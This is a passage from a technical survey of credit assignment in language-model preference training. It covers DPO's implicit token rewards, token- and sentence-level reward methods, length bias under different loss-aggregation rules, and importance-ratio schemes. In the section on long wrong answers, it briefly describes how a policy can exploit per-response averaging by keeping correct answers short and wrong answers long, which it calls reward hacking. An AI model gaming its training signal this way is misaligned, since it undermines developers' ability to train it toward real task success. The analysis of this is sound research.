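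$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is a token reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. The potentials telescope over a complete response, leaving the total reward minus $V^*(s_0)$. Both responses start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels just as $Z(x)$ did, giving the DPO loss again. So when DPO has fitted the preferences, each token's term in the implicit reward is that token's advantage.

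The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to the sum of the token rewards. Both responses must start from the same prompt and run to an end-of-text token, after which no reward follows. The chosen token must also fully determine the next state. This is true of writing text but not of using tools, because a tool's reply can be better or worse than expected, and that luck does not cancel from the sum. Rafailov and colleagues still suggest DPO on complete agent trajectories as a promising direction. The result also assumes that the model fits the preferences perfectly, which a finite set of comparisons cannot guarantee.

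Their evidence for credit assignment is a few examples. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on preferences between Reddit summaries and coloured each token of the two job summaries by its implicit reward. The false salary and the false job level stood out, while the other tokens barely changed. In a second test, they searched for high-probability summaries by keeping several candidates at each token. Keeping five raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over keeping one, but keeping more made the summaries much longer and the win rate fell.

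Even if the theory holds exactly, the token values are forecasts, and they depend on what the reference model tends to write next. To see this, imagine a summary that either leaves out the salary or mentions it, with equal probability under the reference. If it mentions the salary, the figure is right or wrong. A reader gives 1 to a summary with the right figure and 0 to any other. With $\beta=1$, the formula gives these token values for two different reference models:

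| Choice | Reference gets the figure right 50% of the time | Reference gets it right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the salary | +0.26 | +0.36 |
| Leaves it out | −0.36 | −0.57 |
| Gives the right figure | +0.38 | +0.07 |
| Gives the wrong figure | −0.62 | −0.93 |

The reader's opinion is the same in both columns, but the right figure gets more than five times as much credit in the first. With the more accurate reference, most of the credit goes instead to the decision to mention the salary at all.

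Comparisons of whole responses also can't show where the reader's objection arose. A penalty of 1 at the wrong figure leads to the same choices and the same best policy as a penalty of 1 at the end of any summary that contains the figure. The sign of a token's value doesn't show where the objection arose either. Developers often fine-tune on the preferred responses first and use the result as the reference. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average implicit reward of those responses must then fall below zero, because it equals $-\beta$ times a KL divergence under the reference's own distribution. Many tokens in an answer that people liked will therefore have negative values.

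Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that the implicit reward can depend on a response's wording instead of its meaning. They trained small models to rank four hand-written expressions of agreement above four of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. Explicit reward models, which compute a score from the model's internal representation of the whole response, ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. DPO-style implicit rewards ranked about 2% correctly, where guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the paraphrases' rankings in the wrong direction. This happens because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of the words that could have replaced it, which are often synonyms.

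Training on eight sentences is an extreme case. After training on UltraFeedback, a large set of preferences about chat responses, the implicit rewards trailed by less on paraphrased and translated responses, scoring 60% against 67%. They were ahead on mathematics and code, which the training data did not target, scoring 72% against 62%. Razin and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and do not explain why the ranking reverses.

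### Finer signals from the same comparisons

Early attempts to recover the missing detail spread the reward model's score over the tokens. Attention-Based Credit (ABC), from 2024, divides the score in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to a later computation. SCAR, from 2025, uses Shapley values, which credit each part with its average effect on the score as parts are added in different orders. If the shares add up to the original score, the best policy stays the same, as in return decomposition. But these methods add no new judgement, so a flattering falsehood that raised the score gets a larger share of it.

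TLCR, also from 2024, does add information. It labels tokens by comparing a response with an edited version, then trains a second model, a discriminator, on these labels to assign a reward to every token. If an editor changes 250k to 38k, the edit shows where the error is. But the editor is usually an AI system, and the person who made the original comparison may have cared about something else.

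Human annotators also find it hard to label single tokens, because a token often means little by itself. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) uses sentences instead. A segmentation model finds the boundaries, since a full stop may also belong to a decimal number or a line of code. The reward for a sentence $c_i$ is the change in the score of the partial answer:

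$$\hat r(c_i)=r(x,c_1,\dots,c_i)-r(x,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

If the score starts at 0 and is 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 after each of three sentences, the sentences earn +0.2, +0.7 and −0.4. A sentence's reward can be negative even in a good answer, unlike a share of a positive total.

Human labels still apply only to complete responses, so the sentence rewards must be combined into one score for training. Adding them with equal weights makes the intermediate scores cancel and leaves an ordinary response-level reward model. The method therefore learns a weight for each sentence from its relation to the complete answer. A reward model built this way from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using 64,000 comparisons, beat a response-level reward model by 2.7% on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers first.

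The learned weights introduce some bias during reinforcement learning. They depend on the complete answer, so a later sentence can change the rewards of earlier ones. The update misses this effect because it credits each token only with rewards that come after it.

### Weighting DPO's tokens by attention

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, change the weights inside the DPO loss. Their method, AttentionPO, shows the reference model both responses and asks it to name the better one with a single token, "A" or "B". The attention from this verdict to each token of the responses, taken from the model's last layer, becomes the token's weight. A second pass with the responses in the opposite order reduces position bias. The method then averages the two passes, makes the weights in each response add up to 1, and resets the first token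 to the average weight, because models attend heavily to the first token whatever it is. The implicit reward becomes

$$\hat r_a(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}|y|\,a_t\,\ell_t$$

where $a_t$ is the weight. Equal weights of $1/|y|$ give ordinary DPO. In practice the weights are far from equal. In training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the heaviest token in a preferred response typically had about thirty times the average weight. "Yes", "No" and "False" were among the heaviest tokens on average, as were the beginnings of negations such as "doesn't".

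Huang and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on about 60,000 comparisons each. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure percentage win rates against versions of GPT-4, and MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10.

| Starting model and method | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
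| Fine-tuned base model, DPO | 22.88 | 17.70 | 6.54 | 38.54 |
| Fine-tuned base model, AttentionPO | 21.55 | 20.23 | 6.52 | 49.72 |
| Instruct model, DPO | 49.02 | 44.72 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
| Instruct model, AttentionPO | 60.77 | 58.29 | 7.19 | 52.06 |
| Instruct model, AttentionPO with length normalization | 62.00 | 55.69 | 6.79 | 44.59 |

The gains over DPO are 11 points on Arena-Hard for the first model and nearly 12 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval for the second, but there are small losses on other measures.

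The last row comes from an ablation that removes the factor $|y|$, so that the implicit reward is a weighted average over tokens instead of a sum. Other researchers recommend such normalization to counter DPO's bias towards long answers. Here it lowered three of the four scores, Arena-Hard by more than 7 points, and slightly raised the length-adjusted one. Huang and colleagues suspect that the average is the wrong target, because the original goal was to maximize an answer's total reward. They had to raise $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2 to compensate for the missing factor, so some of the difference may come from that setting.

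Another variant asked the model to divide each response into phrases and rate the importance of each from 1 to 5. The model often failed to reproduce the responses accurately, which left only about 10,000 usable training pairs. This variant scored 61.41 on Arena-Hard, 9 points above AttentionPO, but scored lower on the other measures. Phrases may therefore be a fine enough unit for assigning credit, though this variant also trained for five passes over its data instead of one.

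The theory behind the weighted loss is weaker than DPO's because the exact formula for the best policy no longer holds when the weights are unequal. Huang and colleagues bound the distance between their solution and the true optimum, and the bound shrinks as the weights become more equal. With weights thirty times the average and responses of several hundred tokens, the bound far exceeds the largest possible distance for any realistic amount of training, so it provides no guarantee here.

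### From sentences to tokens

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model and PPO but divide the score in two stages. They argue that very fine-grained credit amplifies the noise in a reward model, and that sentences are closer to the level at which people judge text.

The first stage deletes a single word from a sentence, up to three times with different words, and records how the reward model's score and the sentence's internal representation change. A regression then estimates which direction of change in meaning affects the score. A procedure borrowed from bargaining theory compares these directions across sentences and gives each sentence a positive share of the total. In the second stage, a small network that trains alongside the policy divides each sentence's share among its tokens. Finally, the method scales the advantage of the whole response by each token's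 share:

$$A_t=A^{\text{seq}}\left[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right]$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, and $\lambda$ sets how far the method departs from uniform credit. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to PPO's λ. Clipping keeps any single token from dominating the update.

The main experiment trained Gemma-2-9B on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF won 53.0% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and lost 36.5%. It won 51.5% against ABC and lost 38.0%. It won 48.1% against SCAR and lost 43.1%, but this lead shrank to 45.8% wins and 44.1% losses with a larger reward model as the judge. On other sets of prompts, S2T-RLHF still beat ordinary RLHF but lost to ABC on two toxicity tests and to SCAR on a test of harmful requests.

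The ablations give limited support for sentences as the right level of credit. The full S2T-RLHF method beat a sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4%, a wider margin than its 48.6% to 41.6% over a token-only version. Giving every sentence an equal share instead of using the bargaining procedure lowered the win rate against ordinary RLHF by only about 2 points. The case for sentences therefore depends on stability. Over the first 1,000 steps, the training objective changed by an average of 0.001 per step with S2T-RLHF, 0.006 with token-only credit and 0.011 with ordinary RLHF. By steps 5,000 to 6,000 these figures were much closer, at 0.007, 0.010 and 0.011, and the reported spreads are larger than the averages. In one run at about three times the usual learning rate, rewards fell below zero and stayed there for much of training with ABC and SCAR, but not with S2T-RLHF.

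Chen and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a score cannot correct a reward model that prefers the wrong answers. Their method's weights, like AttentionPO's, are also never negative, so neither method can penalise a false sentence in a preferred answer, or in one that scored above expectation, though it may reinforce that sentence less than the ones around it.

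## How does counting tokens make answers longer or shorter?

Training can change the length of a model's answers for two unrelated reasons. The grader may give higher scores to long answers, or the loss may weight tokens differently depending on the length of the answer they belong to. The second effect can occur even when the grader ignores length, so a developer who inspects only the grader will not find it.

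In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the loss and the training data on answer length, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that takes both images and text as input. When they changed only the loss, answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with group sequence policy optimization (GSPO). When they kept GSPO but added harder mathematics problems to the data, answers grew longer. The harder problems need longer reasoning, so long answers earned more reward.

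### Graders that prefer long answers

Singhal and colleagues found the first cause in early work on RLHF, tracing much of the reward gained to longer responses instead of better ones, as *λ-GRPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Later work found the same preference for length in reward models and in the preference data itself. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes how this preference reaches DPO, which has no separate reward model. Reward models that favor long text label many of the training pairs, so the preferred response is usually the longer one.

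A grader that checks only the final answer does not reward length directly, but training with it still lengthens answers if longer reasoning is more often correct. Developers can counter this by lowering the reward for very long responses. In the text experiments on GSPO, the reward fell by up to 0.3 as a response used up the last 4,096 tokens before its limit of 32,768.

### Sums and averages in DPO

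DPO's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the sum of the token log-ratios, so it depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the log-ratio is 0.01 for every token of a 200-token response and 0.03 for every token of a 50-token response to the same prompt. Before multiplying by $\beta$, the sums are 2.0 and 1.5, so the long response ranks first. Averaging over tokens would rank the short one first. If the long response is the preferred one, the pair counts as correctly ranked under DPO, even though training has raised the short response's log-probability, relative to the reference model, three times as much per token.

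Summing also makes the same per-token change count for more in a long response. Raising every log-ratio by another 0.01 adds 2.0 to the long response's total and only 0.5 to the short one's. These effects would largely cancel out if long responses won and lost equally often in the data. When long responses usually win, the model can easily fit the pairs by making long text more likely in general, so the loss amplifies a bias that began with the grader.

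Liu and colleagues explain the effect differently. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probability of each complete response and find that the derivative is inversely proportional to that probability. Long responses have very small probabilities, so their derivatives are very large. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on the choice of variable. The derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses are equal in size. Length matters because training adjusts the probabilities of more tokens in a longer response.

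The simplest remedy is to average. Length-normalized DPO divides each response's sum by its length:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\ell_t$$

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, also drops the reference model. It scores each response by its average log-probability per token and trains the model so that the preferred response leads by a set margin.

LD-DPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps the sum but multiplies the score of each token beyond the shorter response's length by a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, the long response in the example scores 50 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 150 × 0.01 = 1.25, which is now below the short response's 1.5. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the extra tokens.

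Liu and colleagues compared these methods on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The results on AlpacaEval for one of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were:

| Method | Treatment of length | Win rate adjusted for length (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 38.28 | 326 |
| DPO | Sum | 40.21 | 393 |
| R-DPO | Sum, with a correction for the length difference | 41.07 | 318 |
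| SamPO | Sum over equally many sampled tokens | 40.77 | 368 |
| SimPO | Average, no reference model | 39.14 | 374 |
| LD-DPO | Sum, extra tokens at half weight | 44.00 | 308 |

On this benchmark, DPO lengthened the answers of all six models, by 8 to 41%. LD-DPO's answers were 8 to 39% shorter than DPO's, and LD-DPO had the highest adjusted win rate for every model. The comparison favours LD-DPO somewhat, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\alpha$ for each model but list only one setting for each other method.

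SimPO's adjusted win rate beat DPO's for only three of the six models. Its answers were shorter than DPO's for all six, but still longer than before preference training. Averaging therefore did not remove the lengthening, as we would expect if part of it comes from the data. However, SimPO also removes the reference model, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

An ablation on the Llama model suggests that both the preferred and rejected responses contribute to length. Discounting only the preferred responses cut the average answer from 393 tokens to 352, and discounting only the rejected ones cut it to 351. Discounting both cut it to 308. The best setting was never $\alpha=0$, so some of the extra text apparently contains things people want.

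Averaging lowered most scores when applied to the attention-weighted version of DPO, but some developers still use it. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) report choosing length-normalized DPO for a one-billion-parameter mathematics model so that the preference signal would favour neither long nor short responses. They set $\beta$ to 5, much higher than the 0.1 that Liu and colleagues used for ordinary DPO.

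### Four ways to average in GRPO

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but the aggregation rule determines how much each token counts. The original method averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. DAPO, a variant from 2025, averages over all the tokens in the group. Dr. GRPO, from the same year, sums over the tokens of each response and divides by a constant. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method of the same name that averages separately over the tokens of responses with positive advantages and those with negative advantages. It then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each set.

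All four rules divide a token's loss term by the group size $G$ and by a length. They differ only in which length:

| Rule | Divisor for a token in response $i$ |
|---|---|
| Response averaging (original GRPO) | $G\,T_i$, where $T_i$ is the response's own length |
| Token averaging (DAPO) | $G\,\bar T$, where $\bar T$ is the average length in the group |
| Fixed divisor (Dr. GRPO) | $G\,L$, where $L$ is a constant |
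| Balanced Aggregation | $G\,\bar T_+$ or $G\,\bar T_-$, where $\bar T_\pm$ is the average length of responses with the same sign |

The second row holds because a group contains $G\bar T$ tokens in total. For the last row, let $k$ of the $G$ responses be correct. The correct responses contain $k\bar T_+$ tokens, and the average over those tokens has weight $k/G$, so each token has weight $(k/G)/(k\bar T_+)=1/(G\bar T_+)$.

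For example, a group might contain four responses, two correct ones with 100 and 300 tokens and two wrong ones with 200 and 600. Because half are correct, GRPO's advantage is +1 for each correct response and −1 for each wrong one. The table gives the weight of each token in thousandths, with the whole response's share of the total weight in brackets.

| Response | Response averaging | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
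|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 2.50 (25%) | 0.83 (8.3%) | 1.25 (12.5%) |
| Correct, 300 tokens | 0.83 (25%) | 0.83 (25%) | 1.25 (37.5%) |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | 1.25 (25%) | 0.83 (16.7%) | 0.63 (12.5%) |
| Wrong, 600 tokens | 0.42 (25%) | 0.83 (50%) | 0.63 (37.5%) |
| Both wrong responses | 50% | 66.7% | 50% |

Response averaging splits the weight equally between the correct and wrong responses. Token averaging gives the wrong responses two thirds of the weight, because they contain 800 of the 1,200 tokens. Within the group, a fixed divisor splits the weight in the same proportions as token averaging, and a constant of 1,000 would give every token a weight of 0.00025. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation.

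Dr. GRPO's fixed divisor and DAPO's rule weight prompts differently. Wang and colleagues left Dr. GRPO out of their experiments because, within a group of answers to the same prompt, the two rules differ only by a constant factor, the average answer length. But that factor varies between groups, so the fixed divisor gives a prompt whose answers average 3,000 tokens ten times the total weight of one whose answers average 300. Prignano and colleagues divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which also gives more weight to prompts with long answers.

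### Why long wrong answers get off lightly

Response averaging spreads a wrong answer's fixed total penalty evenly over its tokens, so each token of the 600-token answer is penalized a third as much as each token of the 200-token answer. Among correct answers, the shorter one benefits, because each token of the 100-token answer gets three times as much reinforcement as each token of the 300-token answer.

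When the responses come from the current policy, dividing a response's loss terms by its length has the same effect as dividing its advantage by its length. The four responses then have effective advantages of +1/100, +1/300, −1/200 and −1/600. By keeping correct answers short and wrong answers long, a policy can raise these values without solving more problems. This is a kind of reward hacking that can happen even when the grader has no flaws.

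With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong answers receive a penalty only because the baseline is subtracted from their reward. Each wrong answer contributes $-b/|y|$, where $b$ is the average reward and $|y|$ is the answer's length, so the penalty shrinks as the answer gets longer. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if the baseline does not depend on what the model wrote, and dividing it by the answer's length makes it depend on that.

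Liu and colleagues point out in their analysis of GSPO that which effect is stronger depends on the model's accuracy. A model learns to write less if it is usually right and more if it is usually wrong. They consider the effect small in GRPO because the positive and negative contributions to an update roughly balance.

Token averaging almost removes this incentive, since one answer's length has little influence on the average of a large group, and a fixed divisor removes it completely. Huang and colleagues find a different problem with token averaging. For rewards of 0 and 1, they show that the objective is proportional to

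$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+-\bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the group, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the average token terms, without their advantages, on the correct and wrong sides. The longer side gets more weight. In their training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrong answers were consistently longer than correct ones, and the loss drifted far above zero with token averaging. With response averaging and Balanced Aggregation it stayed close to zero.

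Huang and colleagues call this a bias, but giving the wrong side two thirds of the weight does not by itself pull training away from the original goal. The gradient of the expected reward is a sum over all tokens, so long answers naturally contribute more terms to it. The unequal weights may still add noise or make training less stable. Balanced Aggregation restores equal weights but brings back a weaker form of the old incentive. If all wrong answers doubled in length, each of their tokens would receive half the penalty.

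### The Balanced Aggregation experiments

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps each on two sets of math problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. They sampled 16 responses per problem and limited each response to 2,048 tokens for the first model and 8,192 for the second. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over six benchmarks, at its peak during training and at the last step.

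| Training data and model | Response averaging | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8, then 34.5 | 36.0, then 33.6 | 36.3, then 34.2 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5, then 44.8 | 48.8, then 43.6 | 49.3, then 47.0 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1, then 31.7 | 35.4, then 32.9 | 34.2, then 33.2 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1, then 46.1 | 48.4, then 43.5 | 48.8, then 46.4 |

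Balanced Aggregation had the best final accuracy in three of the four settings and lost narrowly to response averaging in the first. It had the best peak accuracy in only two. Huang and colleagues also measured how often at least one of eight attempts was correct, which makes 16 comparisons in all. Balanced Aggregation won ten, and token averaging and response averaging won three each. Token averaging's three wins all came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Polaris. On Polaris with Qwen3-1.7B, Balanced Aggregation finished last on the eight-attempt measure, at 55.5% against 57.3% for response averaging. Most of the differences are small, so Balanced Aggregation's clearest benefit is that it lost less accuracy late in training than token averaging did.

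Huang and colleagues argue that, of the two older rules, response averaging does more harm when lengths vary widely, and token averaging does more harm when wrong answers are much longer than correct ones. Lengths varied more on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the length gap between wrong and correct answers was larger on Qwen3-1.7B, so token averaging should do better on the first model and response averaging on the second. Token averaging did better in six of eight comparisons on the first model, but each rule did better in four on the second, so the experiments support only the first prediction.

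Wang and colleagues found even less difference between token and response averaging. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on answers of up to 2,048 tokens and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 36.5, 42.6 and 51.9% with token averaging, and 35.9, 42.8 and 51.8% with response averaging. Their own method, also called λ-GRPO but unrelated to Sullivan and Koller's, learns during training whether to give more weight to long or short responses. It reached 37.8, 43.8 and 53.5%. The learned setting is trained on the same objective as the model, so it should shift weight towards whichever lengths are associated with success in the current data.

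Prignano and colleagues chose token averaging for the reinforcement learning of Limite 1B, though they acknowledge that both rules introduce a bias that depends on length. They also identify a source of length bias outside the loss. To save time, a training system can add each group of responses to the next update as soon as the group finishes. Short responses finish first, so the model would train on them more often and might learn to shorten its reasoning. Limite's system waits for a complete set of groups instead.

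### One ratio per token or per response

Sampling responses is slow, so developers often make several updates with the same batch. After the first update, the responses come from an older policy than the one in training, and importance ratios are meant to correct for this. For a complete response of $T$ tokens, the exact correction is the product of the token ratios $\rho_t$:

$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t$$

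GRPO uses only $\rho_t$ itself for token $t$. This keeps the noise low but ignores how likely the current policy is to write the text before that token. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s=W^{1/T},\qquad \log s=\frac{\log\rho_1+\log\rho_2+\dots+\log\rho_T}{T}$$

Its main purpose was to stabilize training for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Small changes in this routing can make the ratios for individual tokens jump.

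Taking the root discards information about length. For example, two responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens could both have an average log-ratio of 0.01 per token. Their true weights would be $e\approx2.7$ and $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$, but GSPO would give both $e^{0.01}\approx1.01$. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *VESPO* that GSPO gives two responses the same weight, although their true weights differ, whenever they have different lengths and the same non-zero average log-ratio. The true weights are hardly usable either, because one response with a weight of 22,000 would dominate the batch.

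Clipping makes GSPO's weight even cruder. Shen and colleagues list the published clipping limits as 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above 1. With these limits, both responses in the example would drop out of the update if they were correct and count with a weight of 1.01 if they were wrong.

Limite 1B's training kept a ratio for every token but changed the clipping. A limit on the ratio affects rare tokens first, because raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the ratio, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the ratio by only 10%. Prignano and colleagues instead excluded a token once its probability had changed by more than a set amount and the update would push it further. This let them make 7 to 19 updates with each batch.

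### Why GSPO can shorten answers

GSPO depends on length in the same way as response averaging, although its formula contains no explicit average over tokens. The gradient of $s$ contains the factor $1/T$, so each token of a long response still gets less weight in the update. According to Liu and colleagues, clipping then favours short answers.

GSPO clips whole responses at once, so it excludes many more tokens from the update than GRPO does. A correct response is excluded when its ratio exceeds the upper limit, and a wrong one when its ratio falls below the lower limit. Developers usually set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower limit to encourage exploration, so more wrong responses than correct ones are excluded, and correct ones dominate the update. Since the remaining length bias favours short correct answers, the model's responses get shorter and shorter.

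Their fix, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length. This cancels the $1/T$ and has the same effect on GSPO as the fixed divisor has on GRPO. It doesn't change the weight $s$, which would still be the same for the responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens.

On validation problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 3,940 tokens per answer after training with LUSPO, compared with 2,611 after GSPO. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct averaged 11,014 tokens with LUSPO and 6,757 with GSPO. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was also higher with LUSPO, at 13.9% compared with 11.2% for the smaller model and 76.3% compared with 59.2% for the larger one, so the extra length was not just padding, at least on these problems. On six benchmarks with images, LUSPO averaged 45.6%, compared with 43.6% for GSPO and 44.0% for GRPO, but it trailed GRPO on two of them. When the training data included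 the harder problems that kept GSPO's answers from shrinking, LUSPO also scored higher than GSPO, at 45.9% compared with 43.6%.

Other experiments do not show GSPO shortening answers. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to solve mathematics problems using Python code, and answer lengths grew similarly with GRPO, GSPO and their own method. In one of Shen and colleagues' runs, GSPO's answers rose sharply to more than 3,000 tokens before training collapsed.

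Shen and colleagues also blame length normalization for making answers longer, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues report. When they normalized their own method by dividing the logarithm of $W$ by the length, training collapsed after about 350 steps. Dividing by the square root of the length caused repeated spikes in the gradient. They say normalization let long responses dominate the updates, which led to even longer responses.

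The two accounts may be compatible, because they concern different parts of the update. In Shen and colleagues' formula, a response's gradient is the sum over all its tokens, so long responses have more influence on the update. The unnormalized weight limits the influence of those that have drifted far from the old policy, and normalizing it removes this limit. In GSPO, normalization also divides the gradient by the response's length, which reduces the influence of long responses.

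### Alternatives from 2026

Zhang and colleagues use a different ratio for each token, the product of all token ratios up to and including that one:

$$\rho_t^{\text{cum}}=\prod_{j=1}^{t}\rho_j$$

This cumulative ratio corrects for how likely the current policy is to reach token $t$ and choose it. The ratios of later tokens average to 1 under the old policy, so including them would only add noise. When the two policies are close, the variance of the full product is about $T/t$ times that of the cumulative ratio, so leaving out the later ratios reduces variance most for early tokens.

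A fixed limit would clip late tokens far more often than early ones, because the logarithm of the cumulative ratio is a sum of many small changes. If those changes are independent, the logarithm's typical size at token $t$ grows with $\sqrt t$. The method, called CTPO, therefore widens the limits on the logarithm in proportion to $\sqrt t$. The ratio may lie between about 0.78 and 1.65 at token 100, and between about 0.45 and 4.9 at token 1,000. Up to 20% of late tokens and almost no early ones exceeded the fixed limits, while the rate stayed between about 5 and 10% throughout with the widening limits.

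The proof that the cumulative ratio is unbiased assumes an advantage that depends only on the text up to token $t$. CTPO uses GRPO's advantage, which depends on the complete response, so the proof does not apply. CTPO also keeps response averaging, which penalizes long wrong answers more lightly. Across four competitions, CTPO averaged 51.4% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 47.7% for GSPO and 43.2% for GRPO. With Qwen3-14B, the averages were 58.8%, 55.5% and 54.6%, but CTPO scored below GSPO on one competition and below GRPO on another. Replacing the widening limits with fixed ones lowered the 14B model's average by 3.1 points, and most of that drop came from AIME 2025.

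VESPO, the method of Shen and colleagues, keeps the full product $W$ but passes it through a smooth function in place of clipping:

$$\phi(W)=W^{c_1}\exp\big(c_2(1-W)\big)$$

The function equals 1 when the policy has not changed and falls towards zero as $W$ becomes very small or very large. Shen and colleagues set $(c_1,c_2)$ to (2, 3) for responses with positive advantages and (3, 2) for the others.

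Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026), in *ReSPO*, object that this discards correct answers that the model is in danger of losing. If a correct answer has become less likely since the model wrote it, training should reinforce it more. Long answers are most at risk because small changes accumulate over their tokens. ReSPO therefore gives responses with positive advantages the weight

$$\phi_+(W)=\frac{1+W}{2}\,\exp(1-W)$$

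which rises to about 1.36 as $W$ approaches zero. Responses with negative advantages get a weight that vanishes at both extremes, so a wrong answer that has become much more likely cannot dominate the update.

The earlier example shows the difference. The table gives the weight of a correct response whose average log-ratio is 0.01 or −0.01 per token.

| Length and average log-ratio | True weight | GSPO, before clipping | VESPO | ReSPO |
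|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, +0.01 | 2.7 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 tokens, +0.01 | 22,000 | 1.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 tokens, −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 tokens, −0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.36 |

GSPO treats the four cases almost the same. VESPO and ReSPO both ignore the long answer that has become more likely, but only ReSPO reinforces the one that has become less likely. It gives that answer tens of thousands of times its true weight, because ReSPO is designed to give up an accurate correction in order to preserve such answers.

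Shen and colleagues report that, with eight updates per batch, VESPO brought Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base to an average of 70.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, against 59.1% for GSPO and 57.0% for GRPO. With 64 updates per batch, it still reached 61.8%, while the other two fell below 49%. On an 8-billion-parameter model, VESPO only tied with SAPO, a method that softens clipping for each token.

The lead did not reappear when Chen and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter model under different conditions, including shorter answers and a penalty for length. With eight updates per batch, the averages on six benchmarks were 49.2% for VESPO, 49.7% for GSPO, 49.0% for GRPO and 49.5% for ReSPO. When they reused each batch more, ReSPO pulled ahead, scoring 52.5% with 16 updates and 51.2% with 32, while VESPO scored 49.3% both times. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, ReSPO trailed VESPO slightly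 with eight updates and led by about one point with 16 and 32. These leads are modest compared with the standard errors of 1.2 to 1.9 points for each average. ReSPO led more clearly on the training problems, and its correct answers lengthened faster early in training.

The experiments with CTPO, VESPO and ReSPO limited responses to about 16,000 tokens or fewer, while the SWE-bench agents described earlier averaged 131,000 tokens per episode. Over that many tokens, a tiny drift in the policy can determine whether a successful episode affects training. An average log-ratio of 0.0001 produces a true weight of about 490,000, and both VESPO and ReSPO would ignore the episode. If the average were −0.0001, VESPO would still ignore it, but ReSPO would reinforce it at almost full strength if it had succeeded.

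## Is it better to reward reasoning steps or final answers?

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In one word problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model must work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly found six masks a day, then doubled that because "there are 2 days in a day" and got the right answer, 12. Rewarding the final answer reinforces the whole solution, including the faulty step. Scoring each step could penalize the faulty one, but a person or an automated checker has to find it first.

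### The first comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of rewarding reasoning steps and rewarding final answers on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correct answers reached with at least one wrong step, which human raters estimated from 200 solutions per model.

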